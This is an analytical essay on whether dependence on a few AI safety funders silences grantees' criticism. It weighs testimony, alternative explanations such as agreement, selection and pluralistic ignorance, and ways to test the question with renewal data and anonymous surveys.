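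The list still refutes the belief that Open Philanthropy's grantees never criticize AI companies, which may be all Muehlhauser intended. It is weaker evidence about criticism of funders, because most AI safety donors want people to scrutinize AI companies, and a grantee who attacks OpenAI may please them.

Anthropic is a more sensitive target, since Moskovitz was an early investor. A commenter on *Criticism Thread* also pointed out in 2023 that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Criticism of the company by people who depend on Good Ventures would therefore be better evidence that they feel free to speak. The most popular AI post of the past few years on the EA Forum's list for the criticism tag accused Anthropic of not being candid about its links to effective altruism. Its author posted as "burner2", so readers can't tell whether they had a grant to lose.

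Muehlhauser offered a critical tweet by Matt Reardon, whom he described as an Open Philanthropy grantee, as a replacement for one of the two journalists. Three months later, Reardon used his regular account to publish *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, which chided effective altruists for distancing themselves from the movement after FTX collapsed. The post scored 237 points. Reardon evidently felt free to criticize both the companies and his own community, though neither criticism was about how his funder spent its money.

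### Thorstad's experience and Plant's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized effective altruism for years on a blog now called *Reflective Altruism*. In early 2023 he was working at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre funded by Open Philanthropy and best known for its work on longtermism. He regularly and publicly attacked longtermism while working there, even though it mattered to both the institute and its funder.

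That February, Ozzie Gooen, who ran a small research organization, published a post about who in the movement felt uncomfortable criticizing whom. Thorstad commented that effective altruists continually surprised him with their receptiveness to his criticisms. He said they invited him to speak at conferences, made up many and perhaps most of his readers, and often read his longest and densest posts to the end. He had found them more open, interested and tolerant towards critics than many of his other communities, including highly educated ones. He said he had told a senior academic critic of effective altruism the same thing the day before.

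He qualified this by adding that he could not say he had never met with pushback or been frightened, that he would never be punished for his words, or that he never had to change how he spoke to be heard. He also did not want to speak for people who made other kinds of criticism or were in a different position.

Thorstad's comparison with other communities is the most useful part of his testimony, because some fear of powerful people exists everywhere. If effective altruists treat critics better than most academics do, nervous grantees do not show that AI safety has an unusual problem. But Thorstad mostly criticized ideas, and he had a route to university jobs outside the movement. His risk (p) and potential loss (C) in the condition p × C > B were therefore probably both smaller than those of someone whose whole career depended on AI safety grants.

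Some people thought effective altruists tolerated Thorstad without taking him seriously enough. One forum user praised the institute for employing someone who harshly criticized its best-known theory, but saw little point in asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. Comment counts on the EA Forum are compatible with this worry. Thorstad's essay on existential risk received 67 comments in 2022, while one of his posts about criticism received one in March 2026. The later post was a link to his blog, though, and people may have discussed it there.

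Michael Plant, a philosopher who had also criticized other parts of the movement, was less reassuring in a comment under Gooen's post. Someone who read a draft had told Gooen that they didn't believe discomfort was a problem, and Plant was struck by how often he heard this. He thought some people saw that they and those around them criticized freely, and wrongly inferred that nobody else was holding back.

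Plant suspected that power made this mistake more likely. A person who controls funding tends to work with people who mostly agree with them, and those people may feel safe pushing back on details, while others with more important disagreements say nothing. The person in charge then concludes that everyone agrees and feels free to object.

His argument is a good reason not to rely on the impressions of funders' staff. It also applies to the commenter who could not imagine Open Philanthropy defunding Cremer and Kemp, since that commenter knew the movement's leaders well. It applies less to Thorstad, who disagreed about fundamentals and declined to speak for others.

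Plant also said he spoke to lots of people who found longtermism implausible but had decided it wasn't smart to say so. He thought they were being rational, because longtermist organizations shared a small set of closely connected funders, so a critic had little to gain and potentially much to lose. He added that criticizing longtermist work often meant judging people and how well they ran their projects, while a critic of a global health programme could focus on the evidence.

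This is evidence for the weak chilling claim and some support for the strong one, because Plant was describing many people. But he didn't say how many of them worked on AI safety or needed a grant. Even as a tall, confident man with a doctorate in philosophy, he found criticizing stressful, largely because it is hard to do without annoying people. His acquaintances may have been avoiding that stress as well as protecting their funding.

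### *Doing EA Better* and the missing examples

About ten people, writing as ConcernedEAs, made the fullest case for the strong chilling claim in *Doing EA Better*, a post of more than 20,000 words published on the EA Forum in January 2023. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most either had precarious, grant-dependent jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They withheld their names because they feared for their careers and their chances of ever being funded again.

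They distinguished shallow critiques, which propose small technical adjustments, from deep ones, which suggest that something is fundamentally wrong or criticize prominent people. They thought effective altruists were very open to shallow critiques and remarkably resistant to deep ones. Scott Alexander had argued that specific criticism is often more threatening than broad criticism, which partly conflicts with their account. But both accounts imply that critics take a particular risk when they say a powerful person has done something wrong.

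ConcernedEAs acknowledged that people had several reasons for not publishing deep critiques, but in their experience funding was the most important, which is very close to the strong chilling claim. They accepted that funders were sincere in inviting disagreement, but doubted that this openness would hold. Grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and had close social ties to leading researchers. Some had dismissed scientific work because its authors did not share the movement's values. ConcernedEAs also believed that word of a heretical application would spread among funders. They concluded that the only robust strategy for most people was to "keep your mouth shut".

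The testimony of these ten people deserves weight because they knew the field from inside and took a risk in giving it. But they came together because they were dissatisfied, so they cannot show how most researchers feel. Several of their reasons also suggest that funders choose projects they agree with, rather than punish critics. A grantmaker who turns down a project because he rejects its assumptions may never have heard its author criticize anyone.

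In the comments, ConcernedEAs argued about this with a researcher who had worked at a central effective altruism organization. They told him he was badly placed to judge whether the movement was hostile to criticism, because he was well known and his views were close to its orthodoxy. On examples of suppressed work, they wrote that the chilling effect stopped people from publishing, "so of course there are few examples to point to." They cited *Democratising Risk*, their own post, and comments from several people who said they had kept quiet for fear of losing access to funding and events.

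He answered that people without seniority had benefited from voicing criticism. Leopold Aschenbrenner had earned rich rewards for criticizing the movement's views on economic growth when he was very young. Many readers had also welcomed the recent essay on AI and interest rates, though he had never heard of its authors. That essay later won one of Open Philanthropy's top prizes. He did not think ConcernedEAs would face censure for rational arguments.

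He also objected that they had chosen to publish under a pseudonym and then used that choice as evidence that people have to. He was right that an anonymous post does not show that its authors were in danger. Unless they were lying, it does show that they believed they were, which is all that anticipated retaliation requires. In a sympathetic reply to another critic of the post, a commenter added that support matters most before publication, when authors are still unsure of themselves. Cremer and Kemp seemed to have received little support at that stage. Counting friendly comments on published posts also leaves out the drafts that people abandoned.

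So ConcernedEAs were right that a lack of examples does not refute the claim. But it doesn't support the claim much either, because there would also be few examples if most grantees agreed with their funders. Suppose someone thinks strong and weak chilling are equally likely. She puts the chance of finding few named, specific critiques of funders by their grantees at 90% if chilling is strong and 60% if it is weak. Finding few then raises her estimate that chilling is strong from 50% to only 60% (0.9/1.5).

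She would learn more from finding many such critiques. The probability of finding many is 10% if chilling is strong and 40% if it is weak, so her estimate of the probability that chilling is strong would fall to 20% (0.1/0.5). The strong claim can therefore be tested, but only if its supporters count such critiques as evidence against it. If they explain away every critique by saying its author must have been unusually secure, they are in effect raising the 10% to 40%, and no number of critiques would lower the estimate.

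People who believe that funders chill research can fairly discount open disagreement from a tenured professor or from someone who has already lost the funder's money. Discounting it from a grantee whose renewal is due in six months is harder to justify. The argument that chilled work leaves no trace is not a reason to ignore her.

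## Other reasons people stay silent

A grantee who never criticizes her funder may be afraid of it, but she may also agree with it, dislike quarrels, lack the time to write, or think that nobody shares her doubts. Someone who disagreed strongly may never have become a grantee. The more silence these other causes can explain, the less plausible the strong chilling claim becomes.

### Genuine agreement

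Most people who choose a career in AI safety already think advanced AI is dangerous. They agree with their funders about this before they apply for a grant, so they have no reason to argue against it.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives some idea of how much leaders in the field agree. In February 2026 its organizers surveyed people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for these leaders. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and nobody gave less than 5%. Half of them named a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

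AI researchers in general expect a much longer wait. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of the estimates for when machines could do all human work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to a commenter who compared the two surveys. The questions differed and AI improved a lot between the surveys, but the commenter thought the difference came mostly from who had answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm, and that the group behind it was partly funded by Open Philanthropy and others. If the survey was biased in that direction, the gap between AI safety leaders and other AI researchers may be even wider than it suggests.

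People can also come to agree by taking one another's opinions seriously. Muehlhauser, for example, became less sure of disaster than his own reasoning suggested, and he thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky came more from how they each form beliefs than from politeness.

For example, if three researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 50% and 90%, and each then gives equal weight to her own estimate and the group's average of 50%, their estimates become 30%, 50% and 70%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, though nobody has hidden anything. An outsider might mistake the missing extremes for self-censorship. But Muehlhauser was describing only himself, and he was on Open Philanthropy's staff, not a grantee.

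People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about a lot. Estimates of the risk in the summit survey ranged from 5% to 95%. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment research was going and whether having AI systems do that research was a real plan or just a hope, so no funder could agree with all of them.

Most alignment researchers also seem to doubt that their field is succeeding. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 of them, and its list of donations made on respondents' behalf implies that 93 had grant funding. Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio has an interest in this result because it works on neglected approaches. But if the result is even roughly right, many grantees have criticisms of the research their funders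 support.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether a particular $5 million grant was a waste. Agreement is therefore a good explanation for why grantees rarely attack the premises of AI safety, but a poor one for why they rarely criticize particular grants.

### Selection

A funder can get agreement by choosing whom to pay. Suppose 1,000 people apply for grants, and 400 of them disagree with the funder's strategy. The funder supports 20% of those who agree with it and 5% of those who don't, perhaps because it thinks the dissenters' projects are weaker. It ends up with 120 grantees who agree and 20 who disagree, so dissenters make up 40% of applicants but only 14% of grantees.

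If half of the dissenters in each group publish criticism, 20% of applicants but only 7% of grantees will do so. Someone comparing these figures might conclude that the funding had silenced people, even though funded dissenters were as likely to publish criticism as other dissenters.

Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre AI policy work is an example of selection, since a conservative group that it turns down for this reason has not lost money for criticizing anyone. Habryka thought this reluctance reduced the total money available for such work, because the other donors Open Philanthropy advised declined most of its recommendations. Muehlhauser pointed out that many of Good Ventures' grantees regularly worked with Republicans.

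Muehlhauser also said that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them. This fits AE Studio's surveys, in which only four of roughly 125 alignment researchers and two of about 250 effective altruists called themselves conservative. Open Philanthropy may therefore have had few conservatives to turn down. But Muehlhauser said that much of its AI money had gone into developing talent, so its earlier choices may have affected who was in the field.

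Jason, the reader who had asked Muehlhauser about Good Ventures, did not think people should generally criticize donors for refusing to pay for work that conflicts with their values. But he thought a funder this important to a field had to be fairly open about what it would not support. Someone who cared about a neglected area could then take a well-paid job and donate to it instead of looking for a grant that would never come.

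Selection can harm debate as much as fear does. In the example, 380 of the 400 dissenters get no money. Some will write anyway, but others will need a salary and take other work, and the field will never hear their criticism. A frightened grantee can at least speak privately, or wait until her grant ends. If selection explains the silence, the chilling claim is overstated, but the funder may still be responsible for a narrow debate. A promise from the funder never to punish critics would not help, but a second funder with different opinions might.

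Selection and chilling are harder to tell apart when applicants notice who gets funded. A researcher who sees that successful applicants all share the funder's outlook may leave her doubts out of her proposal. That is a chilling effect even if nobody has retaliated against her.

Event organizers select people too. A commenter named Jan said the summit's organizers had invited people partly for their shared beliefs, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same group, polled them, and reported that leaders in the field agreed. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. One organizer accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. The organizer also said the main lesson was how widely opinions varied.

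Selection by funders is far from complete. Open Philanthropy paid the Forecasting Research Institute millions after its tournament, and Muehlhauser said grantees often argued for different and sometimes nearly opposite policies. Selection also cannot explain people such as ConcernedEAs, many of whom were already living on grants and said they were holding back.

### Avoiding conflict

People often avoid criticizing someone they will see again, even when no money is involved. In his 2023 post, Ozzie Gooen went through the groups in effective altruism and described who found it hard to criticize whom. He wrote that, as a first approximation, everyone is at least a little afraid of everyone else.

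He thought people could criticize global poverty charities fairly easily. When GiveWell began, its staff were not friends with the people whose charities they evaluated. He saw much less public evaluation of organizations working on the long-term future, where potential evaluators attended the same conferences as the people they would judge. He praised one author's yearly reviews of such organizations but noted that they mostly highlighted good work. Even an evaluator who was completely independent of an organization's funder might not want to upset the organization's director.

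AI safety was a partial exception. Gooen saw many candid discussions of strategies and research directions, which fits the open disputes over AI control and slowing AI development. These discussions are less personal than saying somebody runs their organization badly.

Funders also found it awkward to criticize grantees. Gooen had very rarely seen one say anything bad about an organization in public. Funders mainly showed that they thought a project was bad by not funding it, so other people learned very little. Leaders who answer a critic can look like bullies, and they are usually outnumbered and short of time. But they can still act against someone privately, and Gooen thought this combination was disastrous for trust.

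Funders may stay silent because they have nothing to gain from public criticism, rather than because it is awkward. A commenter argued that managers rarely criticize employees in public because they can fire them instead and would gain nothing from the criticism. Gooen replied that firing people is often difficult and controversial. A funder can usually just let a grant run out, so the commenter's explanation may fit funders better than managers.

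If people only disliked conflict, they would be about as reluctant to criticize a colleague as a funder, but Gooen's impression was that they were particularly nervous about funders and top leaders. There were few funders, they seemed to agree with one another, and upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from almost every senior position in the movement. Gooen had done some grantmaking and knew many of the funders, but they still made him very nervous. He suspected that the people best placed to criticize mostly stayed quiet, and that the loudest critics had less to lose but also less useful criticism to offer.

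Gooen's account is therefore evidence for both fear of funders and the more ordinary explanation. He relied mostly on anecdotes and introspection, and said he was not trying to show how severe the problem was. He called it a standard problem for organizations, and asked whether an honest critique of even a nice manager was worth a roughly 3% chance of resentment. That is above the 2% threshold of the researcher in the earlier example, but resentment would usually harm her much less than losing a whole grant.

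Alignment researchers do not seem unusually eager to please. In AE Studio's survey, they scored slightly lower than the general population on agreeableness, though the difference was not statistically significant. Agreeableness is a personality trait that includes cooperativeness. Effective altruists scored significantly higher. Both groups were more sensitive to negative emotion than average, and fewer than 15% of either had a strong taste for risk. A dislike of conflict probably keeps some alignment researchers quiet, but on this evidence it should not make them much quieter than other people.

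### Effort and doubt that criticism will matter

Many criticisms go unpublished because writing them up is a lot of work. During the 2022 criticism contest, one entrant spent the last eight hours of an effective altruism conference in San Francisco asking people what was wrong with the movement. The entrant began by suggesting why these people had not written posts of their own, even though they could win money:

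- They were too busy or too lazy, or found writing hard.
- They had not heard of the contest.
- They did not realize that a passing thought was a criticism until someone asked.
- They were unsure whether the problem was real or they were just being stupid.
- They did not want to answer for a criticism that might be unpopular or wrong.

The list doesn't include fear of funders, but this means little because the entrant guessed the reasons rather than getting them from people at the conference. Fear of holding an unpopular opinion could also include fear of a funder.

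The criticisms people gave when asked are better evidence. Thirteen people supplied more than two dozen. No funder would have punished anyone for publishing many of these, such as complaints about jargon or the size of the quiet room, and people raised them once someone else offered to do the writing. One complaint did concern AI safety grants, and questioned giving a lot of money to young, inexperienced people who wanted to work in the field.

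The entrant tried to find unhappy people at the conference and mostly failed. One person standing alone in a corner was waiting for a meeting and having a great time. A conference is a poor place to look for people who have given up on a movement, so conversations with thirteen attendees cannot show what its most serious critics would say. Writing up the conversations also took the entrant far more work than having them.

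Criticizing a funder may take even more effort than criticizing anyone else. According to Gooen, Nuño Sempere's essay on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants went through several rounds of work before publication, mostly to make it polite and informative. He thought it would have been far less productive without this work.

Adding effort to the earlier condition, a person stays silent when

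p × C + E > B

E is the value of the time and trouble that writing would take. The researcher's critique is worth $2,000 to her. If writing it takes 60 hours that she values at $40 each, E is $2,400 and she won't write it, even if she is certain her funder would never punish her.

The benefit, B, may also be small because critics doubt that anyone will act on what they write. Gooen warned that critics can easily waste a lot of time writing to decision makers, who often think very differently from how critics imagine. A commenter on his post complained that people in AI safety barely engaged even with well-written criticism. The commenter cited a short series of posts on deceptive alignment by a well-qualified machine learning researcher, which had drawn at most one or two thoughtful replies.

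Criticism can also benefit the critic. A commenter on another of Gooen's posts said that long-time effective altruists often described how their criticism had got them a job or more respect. The commenter added that some critics would not see this as a benefit because they did not want to strengthen the movement.

Criticizing charities and AI companies also takes effort, and people write at length about both. Effort can explain why so much goes unsaid, but not why someone would write about an AI company and avoid her funder, unless the funder takes more work to criticize. It also doesn't explain why ConcernedEAs withheld their names after they had already written their long post.

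### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

A researcher may keep quiet because she wrongly thinks she is almost alone in her opinion. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think or feel. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes an early example from a survey of American college students. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

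Similarly, Princeton University students rated their own comfort with alcohol at 5.3 on average but guessed that the average student's was just above 7, Nautilus reported.

The same error can arise among people who watch one another closely. In an experiment by Miller and McFarland, participants who were confused by an assignment did not ask the experimenter for help. They admitted that they feared embarrassment, but assumed that the others had not asked because they understood. People cannot see the embarrassment that others feel, and they tend to overestimate how clearly their own feelings show.

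A grantee with doubts about her funder's strategy could make this mistake at a meeting. She knows she is quiet because she is nervous, but she concludes that her 40 quiet colleagues are satisfied, while some of them conclude the same about her.

AE Studio found errors of this kind when it asked alignment researchers what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought their colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable. But they were very good at guessing which research directions their colleagues found promising, possibly because they discuss these more often.

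Effective altruists misjudged one another's views on which causes to prioritize, a question that bears more closely on funding. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but they predicted that more than 40% would. They also expected AI and other existential risks to rank as the most promising causes, but global health and animal welfare ranked higher.

AE Studio noticed that the pattern of funding matched these predictions better than it matched people's real opinions. It suggested that funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than most effective altruists did, and that people mistook the funders' priorities for the community's. If so, a large funder's spending can make its opinions look more popular than they are. Someone who doubts those opinions may then keep quiet because she feels outnumbered, even if she doesn't fear the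 funder. This could partly explain why Michael Plant's acquaintances kept their doubts about longtermism to themselves.

The evidence for this is limited. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter on the forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compared the results with those of another survey, which differed. AE Studio replied that the other survey had a broader sample, while its own covered people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The result also concerns effective altruists and their causes, and AE Studio reported nothing about whether AI safety grantees misjudge what their colleagues think of their funders.

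Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, offer a mathematical model of how such mistakes affect what people say. In their model a person can speak for an opinion (x = 1), speak against it (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here b is the material benefit of supporting the opinion, and c is what a person loses by speaking on either side. The person's own attitude is y, and ỹ is their estimate of the average attitude, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The weights k₁ and k₂ measure how much they care about being true to themselves and about fitting in. Staying silent always gives u = 0.

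Suppose a researcher leans towards the opinion that a funder's strategy is wrong (y = 0.6) but thinks her colleagues lean the other way (ỹ = −0.4). With b = 0, c = 0.3 and both weights at 0.5, speaking up gives her −0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.2, so she stays silent. If she learns that her colleagues lean slightly towards her opinion (ỹ = 0.2), speaking up gives her −0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1, so she speaks. These invented numbers illustrate how a mistake about colleagues can silence someone who expects no punishment.

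Gavrilets and colleagues also found that pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone staying silent or lying, because people change their own minds faster than they update their beliefs about others. AI safety researchers may be prone to this, since AI is changing so quickly that their impressions of what colleagues think could be out of date within a year.

People who misjudge what others think sometimes become more willing to speak once they are corrected. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) found this among people worried about climate change. But correction might not work for the group described in *Challenges to correcting pluralistic ignorance* (Dixon, Lerner and Bashian, 2024), which surveyed 1,000 Republican voters. Most of them supported vaccines, but vaccine opponents were the main group to underestimate that support, and they were also more willing than supporters to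 share their views. Supporters may have stayed quiet even when they knew they were the majority, because they expected an argument.

### How these causes combine with fear

In the vaccine example, knowing that others agree was not enough because people still expected conflict. Fear of a funder could have the same effect. The model by Gavrilets and colleagues has no funder, but one can subtract a feared penalty of 0.2 from the researcher's value of speaking. After she learns what her colleagues think, that value falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and she stays silent. If she loses her fear but is still mistaken about her colleagues, the value is −0.2, and she also stays silent. She will speak only if she loses her fear and learns what her colleagues think.

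The effort of writing a critique can make even a slight fear of retaliation enough to deter someone. If the researcher's critique is worth $2,000 to her but takes $1,000 worth of work, she has only $1,000 of benefit left to weigh against a possible $100,000 loss. She would then stay silent if the chance of retaliation were above 1%, rather than 2%. An editor who halved the work would raise that threshold to 1.5% without changing anything about the funder.

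People may also overestimate the penalty for speaking. *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on people whose opinions had moved away from those of their political allies, and who hid their new opinions because they expected harsher judgement than they were likely to get. Grantees may have better reason to worry, since political allies cannot usually end someone's salary. But grantees could also overestimate how badly funders would react, especially if nobody tests the belief by speaking.

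A funder that gives no reasons makes this mistake more likely. Gooen noted that people who don't know why someone dislikes them often assume the worst. He had heard, among other stories, that funders disliked someone for skipping the right parties and that they disliked someone for criticizing them. A rejected applicant who believes she was turned down for criticizing a funder may warn her friends, who may then fear a funder that rejected her only because it had run out of money that quarter. In the case of *Democratising Risk*, senior researchers passed this sort of fear on to people with less power.

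The next table describes five hypothetical people who are publicly silent about the same funder. For simplicity, the effort column includes the unpleasantness of a quarrel.

| Person | Effort (E) | Expected loss from the funder (p × C) | Benefit of speaking (B) | Would they speak if the fear disappeared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who agrees with the funder | – | – | – | No |
| Ben, who is busy | $2,500 | $0 | $2,000 | No |
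| Chloe, who is frightened | $500 | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Dev, who is slightly worried | $1,200 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Ella, who is busy and frightened | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,000 | No |

Chloe, Dev and Ella could all truthfully say they fear the funder, but only Chloe and Dev would speak if the fear disappeared, because Ella would still find the critique too much work. Dev would also speak if someone did enough of the writing for him, so calling fear the only cause of his silence would be misleading. Even honest testimony about fear can therefore overstate how much criticism the fear is holding back.

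A sixth person, Farid, disagreed with the funder, failed to get a grant and now works at a bank. He isn't in the table because he has left the field, but his criticism is missing too.

Forum readers see nothing from any of these people. If agreement, lack of time and fear are about equally likely to produce silence, then silence should barely change readers' beliefs about which of them explains it. Whether readers attribute grantees' silence to fear or satisfaction will therefore depend on how much they already trust funders.

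## Observations that would settle the question

Forum readers can't tell why a grantee is silent, but fear, agreement, selection and a dislike of conflict should each produce different evidence elsewhere. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five observable things. "Normal" means about the same as for similar grantees who haven't criticized anyone.

| Observation | Fear of funders | Genuine agreement | Selection | Conflict avoidance |
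|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant renewals after public criticism | Below normal if the fear is accurate, normal if it is mistaken | Normal, with few critics to count | Normal for dissenters whom the funder knowingly backed | Normal |
| Gap between anonymous and named criticism of the funder | Wide, and widest among the people who depend on it most | Narrow | Narrow among grantees | Wide, however much people depend on the funder |
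| What people say once they stop needing grants | Much more criticism of the old funder | Little change | Little change | Little change while they keep the same friends |
| Whom people avoid criticizing | Funders far more than colleagues | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Colleagues about as much as funders |
| A funder's internal records | Fearful answers in surveys, and perhaps staff marking critics down | Few complaints, even in confidence | Staff rejecting dissenters when they first apply | Private complaints, without consequences |

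Renewal decisions are direct evidence of how the funder behaves, but only indirect evidence of whether grantees are afraid. Grantees would behave in nearly the same way under the agreement and selection explanations, so telling the two apart requires information about people the funder turned down.

### Renewals and the funder's files

Coefficient Giving's public database lists grants it has made, so an outsider can see that a critic's grants stopped, but not whether the critic asked for another one. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that outsiders can recognize retaliation only if both the criticism and the lost funding are public. The funder has the missing data, so its own staff or a reviewer with access to the files would have to make the comparison.

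The main confounder is project quality, because people with weaker projects may both criticize the funder more and lose more renewals. Suppose a funder ignores criticism and renews 90% of strong projects and 50% of weak ones. If 60% of critics have weak projects, the funder renews 66% of critics (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%). If 20% of other grantees have weak projects, it renews 82% of other grantees. A reviewer would find a 16-point gap even though the funder punished nobody. Comparing critics with other grantees whose projects had the same staff ratings before the criticism appeared would remove most of this gap.

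A critique can also change what a funder reasonably thinks of its author. *Speak the truth* considers a funder who refuses a critic because the critique was badly wrong and showed poor reasoning. Its author suspects that most people who criticize in good faith and fear this are suffering from imposter syndrome. A reviewer could check whether poor reasoning explains lost funding by asking outsiders to rate each critique without telling them what happened to the person who wrote it. If people who wrote good critiques lost renewals as often as people who wrote bad ones, poor reasoning would not explain the losses.

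Small numbers are another obstacle, since Coefficient's database lists only about 200 AI safety grants for 2025. Suppose a reviewer finds 200 renewal decisions, 20 of them about public critics, and the funder renewed 60% of the critics' grants and 80% of the rest. That 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. Five years of similar decisions, 100 about critics and 900 about others, would cut the margin to about 10 points.

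Emails and staff notes sometimes show people's reasons for a decision, which renewal rates don't. After FTX went bankrupt, its new managers reviewed millions of documents and interviewed former employees. PYMNTS's *FTX Debtors Say Greed, Incompetence Triggered Collapse* reports their finding that the president of FTX's American company had his bonus "drastically reduced" after he complained about how Bankman-Fried and a colleague ran the company. A senior company lawyer also told him to apologize to Bankman-Fried for raising the matter, but he refused. He was an employee, not a grantee of the FTX Future Fund, but similar records could prove retaliation against a grantee by connecting the complaint to the penalty.

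Unlike FTX, which lost control of its files when it failed, a solvent funder decides what to release, and many foundations are reluctant to share bad news. In a survey of 119 foundation chief executives, 37% hesitated to share information about mistakes or failures in their programmes, and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018). Funders that open their files will therefore tend to be those that expect to look good. A promise to publish the results, made before anyone has read the files, would help, though careful staff may never write down that they dislike a critic.

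A reviewer could use the same files to study selection by counting how many refused applicants disagreed with the funder's strategy and comparing their ratings with those of applicants who agreed with it.

### What anonymity reveals and what it misses

Foundations in other fields have tried for years to find out what grantees won't tell them. Many hire the Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, to run a confidential survey called the *Grantee Perception Report*, which compares them with other funders. Over 300 foundations have used it, according to ClimateWorks' *Listening to lead* (2025). A companion survey covers rejected applicants, whom most discussions of selection leave out.

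One foundation explained on the Center for Effective Philanthropy's website why it had not surveyed its grantees itself. It worked hard to be approachable, but thought people would still find it difficult to criticize a foundation if they might lose future funding. Ford Foundation's *In our Grantee Perception Report, there's room for improvement* likewise treats it as common knowledge that grantees struggle to be completely honest with funders. Many grantees outside AI safety are therefore nervous too, which makes the weak chilling claim easier to believe but gives no reason to think AI safety is worse than other fields.

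Some grantees don't answer even when a survey is confidential. When the Packard Foundation confidentially surveyed its grantees in 2018, 629 responded (58%) and about 450 did not. Some were surely busy, but anyone who distrusted the promise of confidentiality would also be among them. Packard posts its reports publicly, which was unusual at least in the early years. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Are Nonprofits Ready to Give Foundations Direct Feedback* (2015) counted only 26 public reports since 2009.

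These surveys mainly measure what grantees think of a foundation, not how much they hold back. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *48% of Charity Leaders Say Foundations Are Oblivious to Their Needs* comes a little closer to measuring that. Nearly 75% of the leaders surveyed lacked money for training in executive skills, and foundations may not have known that they wanted it. Asking for training criticizes nobody, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the only reason foundations don't know what grantees need, although some leaders may worry that asking makes them look weak.

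In AI safety, some of the data may already exist. Levine described a grantee survey, and Coefficient could publish the totals from any rounds it has kept.

Stuart Buck, who had seen the problem from the funder's side, said in a forum comment written after *Doing EA Better* that even anonymous surveys won't show what grantees really think, because someone with a very specific criticism can't say much without revealing which grant they mean and who they are. This is a particular problem in small fields. Suppose a funder has 200 grantees. A respondent who mentions that she does technical research might be one of 80, and if she adds which programme officer handled her grant, one of ten. If she also describes how the officer changed the terms in March, she can probably be identified.

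Buck thought Open Philanthropy was more transparent and more welcoming to critics than almost any other philanthropy, but he had noticed that people didn't ask some obvious questions. His example, which concerned global health rather than AI safety, was Open Philanthropy's $70 million gift to the Gates Foundation, whose endowment was $55 billion in 2021. The only criticism he had seen of the programme behind the gift came from another funder, which did not depend on Open Philanthropy. He acknowledged that there might be a good answer and that he might have missed other critics.

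Buck's point means that a survey can find little specific criticism even when people have plenty. An interviewer from outside the field could collect the details in confidence and publish only totals, such as how many grantees described a particular grant they considered a mistake. Other researchers would then know whether such criticism was common, though not which grants it concerned.

The same interviewer could measure the gap between anonymous and named criticism by asking a random half of grantees to sign their answers. Suppose that among grantees who get most of their income from one funder, 45% criticize its strategy anonymously and 15% do so under their names, while among those with several funders the figures are 40% and 30%. The gaps are then 30 points and 10 points. If grantees only disliked conflict, the gaps should be about equal, so the extra 20 points would suggest fear of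 the funder. The main confounder is that dependent grantees are often junior, and junior people may be more nervous about criticizing anyone.

### Colleagues and employers

If people in AI safety mainly fear funders, they should be noticeably freer in criticizing everyone else. Colleagues can also apply a lot of pressure, at least in universities. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a review of censorship in research, cites a national survey of American faculty in which 34% said peers had pressured them, while between 4% and 11% had faced discipline, or threats of it, for their teaching or research. Peer pressure was at least three times as common, though it may have frightened people less.

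Pressure can also come from employers. The forum post *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing* asked people in effective altruism to rate the pressure against publicly disagreeing with their manager or organization, on a five-step scale from none to extreme. A comment by the researcher Saulius Šimčikas prompted the post. He said that managers at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had told him off for an email to Open Philanthropy in which he wrote that effective altruists shouldn't fund many wild animal welfare researchers, because he did not find the cause very promising.

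In this account, Open Philanthropy did nothing to Šimčikas. But his employer objected to something he had told a funder about where its money should go, so funding could easily have been the reason. Habryka, who then managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he could tell one researcher's opinion from a whole organization's and expected other funders could too. The post's author, a contractor for a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had publicly disagreed with both the group and their own manager, felt only mild pressure, and had no trouble renewing the contract.

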